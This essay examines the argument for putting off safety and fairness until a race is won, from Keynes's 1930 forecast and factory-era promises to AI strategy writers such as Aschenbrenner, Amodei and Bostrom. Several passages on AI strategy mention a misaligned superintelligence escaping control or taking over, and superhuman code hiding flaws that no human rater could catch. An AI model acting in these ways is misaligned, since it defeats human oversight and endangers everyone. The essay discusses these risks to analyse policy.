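# Putting Ethics Off Until a Race Is Won: The Historical Record and the Case of AI

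## What does it mean to put ethics off until a race is won?

Competitors in many kinds of race say that safety or fairness must wait until they have won or grown rich. Versions of this argument appear in the early years of factories, in wartime appeals to soldiers and colonial subjects, in weapons programmes and in the growth of internet companies. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make it too, saying that a careful company should get ahead first and then use its advantage for safety. The argument has some merit, since a loser cannot protect anybody and a poor country has little to share. But the people who make it are asking others to wait, and whether those others should agree depends a good deal on what earlier winners did after winning.

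### The parts of a deferred commitment

A deferred commitment is a promise to act safely or fairly, but only after a later event such as victory, market dominance or abundance. It has four parts: the promiser, the claimant (the person or group owed the safety or fairness), the thing promised, and the trigger (the event or date when the promise falls due). If any part is missing, nobody can say afterwards whether the promiser kept the promise. For example, a mill owner might tell his weavers that he will cut their working day from twelve hours to ten once he has paid off the bank. The mill owner is the promiser, the weavers are the claimants, the shorter day is the thing promised, and the last payment to the bank is the trigger.

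American lawyers divide a promise in much the same way. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) gives the standard definition of a promise as a show of intention to act in a specified way, made so that the other person is justified in taking it as a commitment. The person who hears the promise is the promisee, and anyone else who would gain from it is a beneficiary. Few deferred commitments are contracts, and the claimants can seldom sue, but the moral duty does not depend on a court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), this duty is unusual because people take it on voluntarily and owe it only to those they promised, unlike the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone.

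That contrast matters for the difference between "safe later" and "fair later". A mill owner who promises to put guards on the looms after he has paid the bank is offering the weavers very little, because he already has a duty not to maim them and is asking to postpone it. A promise to share profits later may create a claim that did not exist before, or at least was open to reasonable dispute. The harm from delay also differs, because an owner can pay late wages with interest, but a late guard does nothing for a weaver who has already lost a hand.

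A promise also differs from a forecast, a statement that fairness or safety will follow growth by itself. An owner who remarks that hours will shorten everywhere as trade expands has made a forecast. If hours stay long, he was mistaken, but he has broken no promise, and the weavers have no one to hold to account. Speakers slide between the two because they can let a statement pass as a promise when they want people to wait, then treat it as a forecast when people ask them to deliver.

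Putting ethics off until a race is won can mean delaying a known obligation or delaying the work of finding out what one owes. There is a respectable case for leaving hard moral questions to people who will know more, provided nobody acts in the meantime in a way that settles the answer. But postponing the inquiry leaves the people who are owed something with no standard to hold anyone to. The winner will write that standard after winning, when he has the most to gain from a lenient one.

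### Six verdicts

A deferred commitment can stand in one of six ways, and the mill owner can illustrate them all.

| Verdict | What the mill owner does |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | He makes the last payment and starts the ten-hour day the next morning. |
| Kept late | He starts the ten-hour day six years after the last payment. |
| Kept in part | He cuts the day to eleven hours, or to ten for the men only. |
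| Dropped before it fell due | With two years of payments left, he announces that the twelve-hour day will stay. |
| Broken | He makes the last payment and carries on with twelve hours. |
| Not yet due | He is still paying the bank. |

The verdict doesn't take the owner's motives into account. If he gives way only because of a strike or a statute, he has still kept his promise, though late. But the pressure should be recorded alongside the verdict, because it affects how far anyone should trust the next owner. Forecasts, unlike promises, are judged only by whether they come true.

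Commercial law can treat dropping a promise early as a breach, even though giving notice may make it seem a lesser wrong. New York State Senate's *Anticipatory Repudiation* (2014), the text of a section of the state's commercial code, covers cases where one party to a sale renounces a performance not yet due. If the loss would substantially impair the value of the contract to the other party, that party can wait a reasonable time for the performance or go straight to the remedies for breach. The weavers have no such remedies, even though they have already worked some of the long days that they were trading for the short ones.

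### Keeping a promise to the wrong people

Suppose the loan runs for thirty years, and the owner or his son then pays it off and brings in the ten-hour day as promised. By then, many of the weavers who heard the promise have left or died. The workers who replaced them, whose day is now two hours shorter, were children or not yet born when the owner made it.

Whether the owner has kept his promise depends on who had a claim to it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over what the promiser does in that one matter. A dead weaver cannot use that authority to insist on the shorter day or to release the owner from his promise. In contract law terms, the new weavers are beneficiaries, who receive the shorter day without having given anything for it, while those who worked long days for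 thirty years receive nothing.

Some claimants are groups that outlive their members, such as a trade union or a colonised people, and many parents would gladly wait for their children's sake. A promise to such a group can be fully kept by honouring it to the members' successors. But "kept late" may be the right verdict for the group even when the individuals who waited got nothing, and the next people asked to wait won't learn this from a record that gives only the verdict.

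### Keynes's hundred years

The best-known request to put ethics off came from the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He first gave the essay as a talk to small societies in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during the Great Depression.

He thought that the ordinary person's standard of living had never permanently doubled between antiquity and about 1700. Then capital began to accumulate at compound interest, inventions multiplied, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold. If capital kept growing by 2 per cent a year, there would be about seven and a half times as much of it in a century, and technical efficiency was improving too. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. Assuming no important wars and no important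 increase in population, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. People would still want something to do, so they would share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week.

The essay's moral argument rests on that arithmetic. Keynes held that his contemporaries put up with customs they knew to be "distasteful and unjust" because they helped capital to accumulate. Once accumulation mattered less, people would be free to discard these customs and to see the love of money as a kind of illness. But for at least another hundred years, he wrote, they would have to pretend that foul conduct was fair, because "foul is useful and fair is not". He postponed inquiry as well as better conduct, saying that people would look into the drive for gain "more curiously than is safe to-day" only in the age of plenty. He did hedge, ending with a warning not to overrate the economic problem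 or sacrifice more lasting things to its "supposed necessities".

The growth Keynes predicted came, despite a world war that began nine years later. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that British output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level. That is growth of about 2 per cent a year, close to the top of Keynes's range, even though Britain grew more slowly than most other advanced economies. Britain passed the fourfold mark some time in the 1990s.

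Working hours did not fall nearly as fast. They had been falling for decades when Keynes wrote, so he had some reason to expect the fall to continue, and over the long run it has been large. According to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025), workers in most early-industrialised countries put in more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and about half that now. The comparison is rough because the figures before 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while the later ones cover everybody in work. By Crafts's count, British men averaged 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a fall of about a quarter. Keynes's fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, implied a fall of more than two thirds. Between 1981 and 2011, output per person rose by 76 per cent and men's hours fell by 11 per cent.

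Working hours fell by different amounts in other countries. OECD figures in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT, show that the average American worker's year shrank by only 3 per cent between 1985 and 2016, and the average German's by 16 per cent. In October 2026, four years before Keynes's date, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average private-sector working week at 34.4 hours, more than twice what he predicted.

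Commentators usually conclude that Keynes was "far off the mark", as Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* puts it. That is fair for the working week, but Crafts shows that it is too harsh if one counts leisure over a whole lifetime. A twenty-year-old British man could expect under five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011, and his expected lifetime leisure rose by 42 per cent. Crafts estimates that a forecast in Keynes's spirit would have implied a rise of about 56 per cent. If unpaid work at home also counts as free time, the rise was 58 per cent, slightly above that forecast. So a large part of the leisure did arrive, though much of it came after 65, and Crafts argues that people keep working long hours partly to pay for it. His figures cover only men in one country, and his version of what Keynes would have said about retirement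 is a reconstruction.

The change in values is harder to measure, and there is little sign of it. Keynes expected people to call usury a misdemeanour again, but lending at interest is still the ordinary business of banks. He saw the rich of his day as an advance guard who would show everyone else how to live with leisure, and thought they were doing it badly. Their successors have less leisure. In time-use diaries that Crafts cites, highly educated British men did more paid work in 2014 than in 1974. They also did more than men with little education, a reversal of the older pattern. None of this proves that people admire money as much as they did in 1930, but society would probably look different if it no longer needed the pretence Keynes described.

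Keynes's essay is a forecast, and nobody broke a promise because nobody had made one. Keynes had no power over working hours or morals in 2030 and never claimed any. He wrote that "we" would be free to discard unjust customs, but named no government, employer or class that anyone could hold to it. He expected the change to come gradually, mostly through compound interest and invention. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* lists the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller among others who forecast very short working hours, and no one could hold them to their forecasts either. Keynes was right about growth, partly right about leisure and, so far, wrong about values.

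Keynes was still making a real request. He asked living people to go on honouring avarice, and what he offered them in return was a prediction about other people's lives. A reader aged twenty in 1930 would be a hundred and twenty by the time he said they could stop. The essay's title, "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", refers to the later generation that would benefit.

Keynes also knew that a postponement can be renewed indefinitely. A little before the passage on fair and foul, he quotes a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor calls on a professor to collect a debt of two thousand pounds. The professor offers, as he does every year, to double the debt if the tailor will wait another year, and the tailor agrees. Asked whether he will ever have to pay, the professor says he won't, because the tailor will go on doubling the debt until he dies. Keynes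 meant this to mock people who live only for the future, but his own wait of "at least another hundred years" has no end date either.

### What a record of promises can support

No register of deferred commitments exists from which to draw a fair sample, so writers pick the cases they have heard of. That favours broken promises, because an owner who cut the working day when he said he would gave nobody a reason to strike, petition or write a pamphlet. The evidence also comes only from winners, since a firm that went bankrupt or a government that lost its war never reached the point where its promise fell due. People who are good at winning may not be typical in how they treat their promises.

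When a trigger is vague, it is also hard to tell whether the promise has been broken. Courts will not enforce a contract unless its terms are certain enough to show whether a breach has occurred, as Davis's course materials explain, and many deferred commitments would fail that test. "Once we are profitable" could mean after the first profitable quarter or after the tenth profitable year, so the promiser can honestly say the promise is not yet due while a critic honestly says it has been broken. The best a historian can do is name the earliest date at which a reasonable claimant could have asked for the promise to be kept, count the delay from there, and say how much the verdict depends on that choice.

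For these reasons, we can't use a tally of kept and broken promises to estimate how often such promises are kept. If seven out of ten famous promises failed, the eleventh does not necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of failing. Hand-picked cases are more useful in pairs, where two promisers said similar things, only one kept the promise, and enough evidence survives to ask what was different.

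## How does the argument for winning first run in AI strategy?

Keynes asked people to put up with injustice while capital grew. Writers on AI strategy make a similar request, but they add that if careful people slow down to be careful, somebody worse will win the race. The win-first argument is that a careful actor should gain the lead before spending effort on safety or fairness. The lead is how far one competitor is ahead of the next, in time or capability. The argument has five premises.

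1. Competitors are racing to build very powerful AI, and coming first will bring a decisive advantage.
2. If a careful competitor slows down, a less careful one will win.
3. A careful competitor with a lead can later spend it on safety.
4. Once ahead, it will choose to spend the lead that way.
5. Whatever it owes other people in the meantime, it can pay afterwards.

Few writers assert all five premises in one place. If premises 1 to 3 hold, winning makes safety possible. Safety is likely only if premise 4 also holds, and the people who are waiting have a reason to accept the wait only if premise 5 does.

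### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares the military value of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to the technological lead of twenty to thirty years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. The war killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would produce a century of military inventions in less than a decade.

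He also argued that a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or by moving computing power to safety research, while a country two months ahead would have too small a lead to do so. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, he wrote, it would offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology.

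This proposal has the outline of a deferred commitment. The United States is the promiser, its rivals are among the claimants, and the trigger is American victory becoming clear. But Aschenbrenner held no office and could not commit anyone to it, so he was recommending a promise for a government to make.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would scale up quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries that supported it. He made the case again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), comparing a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. But Amodei doesn't want to put off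 all safety work. The same essay calls for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models now, in four areas of risk, with a government power to block their release.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is subtitled "Winning the Race". In the preamble, President Trump called holding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's opening, which Asia Times quoted, compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. In these passages dominance is the goal, and there is no mention of using a lead to work on safety later.

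Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has applied a similar order to fairness. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he put off wide distribution but not safety. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country.

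### Is there a race, and can anybody win it?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won a race for electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. Alexander thought AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if a system could improve itself almost overnight. But then nobody would have time to correct its aims between versions, and the winner would probably lose control of it. So there is no race to win if AI is an ordinary technology, and anyone who expects a sudden leap should worry most about alignment. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy would damage American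 national security.

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example falls between Alexander's two cases. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours with better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, not a wholly new kind of weapon, but this took a technological lead of decades. Whether AI could open a comparable gap in two or three years depends on how much it speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Alexander doubted that it would, because computing power is often the bottleneck, but more recent evidence counts against his view. Amodei reports that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the cycle in which AI helps to build better AI may already be in its early stages.

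Rendall and his co-authors oppose racing, and they doubt that China has joined in. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, a highly capable AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Much of the lobbying that invokes a race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in the outcome. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, so Americans acting on premise 1 could make it true. Even Aschenbrenner's essay placed China's full effort in the future, after its leaders "wake up" to what AI could do.

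Even if the race is real, the winner may not stay ahead for long. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to outrun its rivals. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Advocates of racing can answer that a gap in test scores isn't the same as a gap in power, and that a few months might be decisive when progress is very fast. Aschenbrenner thought this plausible, but he also thought that a two-month lead left no margin for safety. This makes the rest of his case harder, because a lead could be long enough to win the race but too short to allow a slowdown for safety.

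### If the careful slow down, do the careless win?

Opponents of racing accept much of premise 2. Rendall and colleagues agree that building AI without regard for safety is faster and easier. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the people behind several dismissed safety concerns. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

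They dispute the idea that the only choices are to race or to lose, because competitors could also slow down together. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Aschenbrenner had already called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because the reward for cheating would be too great. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. In AI, a secret crash programme could bring dominance if a lead of a few months is enough to secure it.

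Nobody has solved that serious problem. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would need monitoring that states might refuse, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if limits on development failed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a narrower deal in his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both might suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

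Abiri questions whether taking care slows AI development much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards for cars helped to create Tesla and BYD. Car emissions differ from AI safety, where precautions would mainly require months of delay or a large share of a company's computing power. If precautions took no time or resources, there would be no reason to put them off.

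Premise 2 also leaves open which competitor is the careful one. An official in Beijing could make Aschenbrenner's argument with the names swapped, and two companies in the same city can each believe the other is the reckless one. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, which may leave the decision to the least cautious of them.

### Can a lead buy safety?

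The case for leaving safety work until late rests on the claim that the work goes faster once the dangerous system exists, or nearly exists. In *Superalignment*, another essay in his series, Aschenbrenner explained that developers steer current models by having people rate their output, which will fail when people can no longer judge it. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a security flaw. His plan was to align systems somewhat more capable than humans, then use them as automated researchers to align their successors. He was optimistic that this would work but called the prospect terrifying, because AI might go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in less than a year.

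Bostrom puts the question of timing into mathematical form, counting only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once is better than never launching when

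(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

Waiting lets safety work reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Call the initial risk p, the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks it r, and the annual death rates before and after a successful launch m₀ and m₁. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

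or zero if that comes out negative. Take Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. An initial risk of 20 per cent then justifies a wait of about eight months, and a risk of 50 per cent justifies a little over nine years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait, since in one case the work is soon done and in the other waiting buys little.

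In a fuller version of the model, the pace of safety progress varies. Researchers make moderate progress before AGI exists. Once they can study the real system, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which progress slows. A short pause between building the system and fully deploying it therefore improves safety more than the same delay earlier on, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

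*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what such a pause might achieve. The leading developer uses a full twelve-month lead for the pause and moves its research computing to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast. Some of that knowledge goes out of date before later models arrive if the pause comes too early, while a late pause protects less of the development path. In one version, the best time to start is a little over nine months in, and the pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 27 per cent. This large reduction still leaves a high risk, and it depends on the developer having a year's lead and using all of it.

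Real leads are shorter. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. The race can also reduce the safety work that the lead is supposed to allow. Rendall and colleagues expect it to divert time and resources from alignment research and to make cooperation on safety harder.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has met moral objections as well. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads it as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when he is right about the odds, and a commenter on the web forum LessWrong objected that the paper's analysis ignores the patient's preferences, since a social planner decides whether and when to operate.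 Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

### Would the winner spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner saw the danger in trusting a winner, writing that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and impose a grand plan. He hoped America's constitutional tradition would hold. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued dominance while showing little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator to power at home.

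An administration's attitude can change, and Amodei welcomed an executive order from this one as a small step towards a larger role for government in AI. A stronger defence of premise 4 appeals to self-interest. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the winner along with everyone else, so even a selfish winner has a motive to be careful. But this motive covers only safety, and a selfish winner would still keep more by not sharing.

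Self-interest may also fail to make a leader cautious while a rival is close behind. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. A leader who is a few months ahead can therefore sincerely say that the race isn't over and that it is too early to give up any of the lead. Aschenbrenner's trigger is the point at which American victory is clear, and the Americans would judge when they had reached it.

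Aschenbrenner cited the United States' handling of nuclear weapons as a precedent. It took the lead, then offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. He called this the only path "that's been shown to work". AI companies' pledges to pause are a more recent test of the same premise. Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely be given full control of AI, and wants checks on both. If he is right, premise 4 needs institutions that can make the winner behave well, and it would be safer to build them before anyone wins.

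### Can the winner pay afterwards?

Premise 5 is easiest to believe about money. Amodei writes that fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Alexander goes further and imagines AI bringing thousands of years of progress within a few years. He thinks whoever controlled that world would have so much to give away that dividing it would no longer feel like a pressing problem, unless the ruler was a sadist. Both statements are forecasts. Amodei suggests ways to distribute the money, such as a basic income financed by taxes on the companies concerned, but a legislature would have to enact them.

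The same reasoning can extend to almost every problem except alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set out the case before disputing it. According to this argument, a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them, so people should work only on alignment now. Waiting makes sense for some tasks. For example, there is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs shortly before AI can do it far faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave such problems to future AI, because some decisions will come early and be hard to reverse. If an autocrat has used AI to entrench himself before an aligned superintelligence exists, its advice on fair government may come too late.

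A philosophical version of premise 5 puts off the question of values. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposed that humanity should first reach a position where the risk of destroying itself is low and stays low. It could then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is worth having, a stage he called the long reflection. William MacAskill took up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worried about lock-in, where early choices become too hard to reverse, and wanted to keep options open until people knew more.

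The long reflection requires more of a winner than the win-first argument does, because the winner must also put off irreversible choices. But somebody has to enforce that restraint, and whoever can stop everyone else from settling the future early is already in charge during the reflection. If one country or company gained that power by winning a race, the discussion would take place on its terms. A defender can reply that extinction would prevent any reflection, and that an imperfect discussion is better than none. That is a good reason to put survival first, but it doesn't show that a single winner is the way to secure it.

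### Is it fair to make people wait?

The Russian exile Alexander Herzen objected to making people wait for a promised benefit, even if it does eventually come. In the opening dialogue of *From the Other Shore*, which he dated the last day of 1847, shortly before the revolutions of 1848, a speaker asks whether people now alive should serve as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on. The speaker calls an infinitely distant goal a trap and says workers need something nearer, at least their wages or some pleasure in the work.

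In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King objected to white moderates who told Black Americans that they shared their goal but not their timing. He answered that "wait" had almost always meant "never", and that no one had the right to set the timetable for another man's freedom.

In 1938 the revolutionary Leon Trotsky defended violent methods on the grounds that they served the liberation of mankind. The American philosopher John Dewey replied in an essay called *Means and Ends*. He accepted that only results can justify a method, but objected that Trotsky had deduced his method, class struggle, from a supposed law of history without examining which methods would bring liberation about. AI strategists make a similar mistake if they deduce from the logic of races that winning leads to safety, without looking at what past winners have done.

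In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls allowed a society to limit equal liberty temporarily, but only as far as it must to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy it. Once the society can secure basic liberties effectively, they take priority over economic gains. Rawls cited Herzen's remark that history is unfair to those who come early, because later people profit from their work without making the same sacrifices. A supporter of the win-first argument could appeal to Rawls by saying that nobody will be free if an autocracy gets superintelligence first. But under Rawls's condition, the supporter would have to show that there is no other way and that the wait leads to liberty for all, and a promise of greater wealth isn't enough.

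Bostrom points out that slowing down makes people wait too. About 170,000 people die every day, and the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch and often the least time left. He finds that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. This is a difficulty for anyone who quotes King or Herzen in favour of a pause. But his argument from the worst off depends on premise 5, because a poor patient gains from an early launch only if somebody delivers the medicine. Bostrom leaves aside whether citizens of the leading country would benefit more than others.

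Bostrom also explains how a delay can keep renewing itself. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water thinks "not today", and thinks it again the next day. Even if nobody is weak-willed, each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to put things off. Bostrom worries that people might never launch superintelligence, though he expects rivalry to prevent this unless a single actor dominates. A winner could likewise keep putting off the ethical duties it postponed during the race, since it would have no close rivals to hurry it.

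### Which premises can history test?

Earlier races offer little evidence on premises 1 to 3. How long a lead in AI lasts, whether a treaty could hold, and whether safety research speeds up near the end depend mostly on the technology itself. Premises 4 and 5 are about what people do after they get ahead, and these can be tested against the many cases in which factory owners, governments and companies have done so. If the winners mostly used their advantage to make others safe and dealt with the problems they had put off, that would support the win-first argument with evidence its advocates seldom provide. If they did so only under pressure, anyone who now asks others to wait should be able to say where the pressure on an AI winner would come from.

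## Why might a promise made before victory be broken after it?

According to premises 4 and 5 of the win-first argument, a winner will choose to be careful and will give others what it owes them. Both premises would fail if the winner had promised this dishonestly, but they might also fail if it had been sincere, because winning changes what it needs from other people. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce is no longer the best plan when the time comes to carry it out.

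### A promise worth making but not worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of why such promises are broken. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the best thing the government can do is protect them. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. A government encourages inventors by promising them a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. In both examples, the government is well informed and wants only what is good for its citizens.

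A competitor in a race also wants something for itself, which makes matters worse. A game with two stages illustrates this. In the first, a company leading a race needs public support worth 30 to it, and in return promises a benefit that will cost it 20 after it wins. The trade would leave it 10 better off. In the second, the company has won, and further support is worth nothing to it. Keeping the promise would still cost it 20, while breaking it would bring only penalties, lost reputation or guilt. The company therefore keeps its promise only if those harms amount to at least 20.

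Suppose breaking the promise would cost the company 5. The company would end up with 25 if it took the support and broke its promise, but only 10 if it kept it. If the public sees this coming, it withholds its support and the company gets nothing. The company then loses 10 because it is free to break its promise, so it should be willing to spend up to 10 to give up that freedom, for instance by putting the promised money in a trust that it can't reopen. It could also promise less. If breaking a promise would cost it 12, the public can believe it when it promises a benefit costing 12 or less.

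Kydland and Prescott recommended binding rules. When they won the Nobel prize in economics in 2004, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited them, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, with turning economists' attention from single decisions to the design of institutions. The Academy also traced the central bank reforms of the 1990s to their work.

### When victory shifts the balance of power

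Victory may also make a promise safer to break, because the winner is now stronger than the people who would punish the breach. This is an example of the commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible if the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, used this problem to explain why two states might fight a war that both would rather avoid.

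Suppose, in his model, that two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on. The winner takes everything for good, and a war costs the declining state 1. If the declining state fights now, its expected payoff is 70 per cent of 10, minus 1 for the war, or 6. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. From next year the rising state can demand 90 per cent, because the declining state would do no better by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, compared with 6 for fighting now.

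Both states would prefer a permanent split that gave the declining state 6.5 (65 per cent) and the rising state 3.5, because each would avoid the losses of a war. But the rising state has no way to bind itself not to demand more later. Fearon stresses that neither side misjudges the other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an invasion.

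Aschenbrenner's plan has this problem. He would have the United States offer China non-interference once American victory is clear, but China would receive the promise just as it lost the means to enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, argues that such problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

The same problem can arise between classes. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their model, a rich minority rules, and the poor majority can overthrow it only in occasional years when conditions favour revolt. In such a year, the rich can offer money or the vote. Money would cost them less, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. If conditions favour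 revolt one year in ten, the poor can expect payments in only about one year in ten, so they may prefer to revolt. The vote lets them set taxes even in years when they can't threaten revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson interpret franchise extensions in several countries this way, including the British Reform Acts. They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed. Surprisingly, their model also implies that if the poor are well organised and often threaten revolt, the rich will have to keep paying, so the poor can believe their promises without getting political power. This might explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state while its old elite still ruled. But Acemoglu and Robinson amended the proposition behind this result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2018), subtitled "A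 Correction", and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on the amendment. Exactly when an elite will grant votes rather than money is therefore open to argument.

### Promises that nobody decides to break

In the worked game, the company weighs up its promise and drops it. Promises can also fail without any such decision.

A promise to act "after we win" comes due only if the race ends. Wars end, and a patent race ends when somebody gets the patent, but a commercial race may go on indefinitely. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can always improve their systems. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the risk of disaster is low and the firms care little about the distant future, the only possible outcome from an even start is that both race forever. A company in that position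 could keep racing without breaking a promise to slow down after winning, because it would never win.

Waiting can also raise the cost of keeping a promise. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought machines to suit them, whether or not it was the best layout. Other economists later disputed the evidence that a rival layout was better. W. Brian Arthur modelled the general process, known as lock-in, in 1989. When each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, a small early advantage can grow until even people who would have preferred the alternative choose the leader. In the worked game, lock-in might raise the cost of a benefit from 20 at the start to 50 by the end of the race, and a penalty of 20 would no longer be enough.

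A company may reply that it can't write good rules until it knows what its technology does. David Collingridge described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Anyone who postpones a commitment until they know more may therefore find that the technology is already locked in. Collingridge advised people to favour technologies whose mistakes would be cheap to correct.

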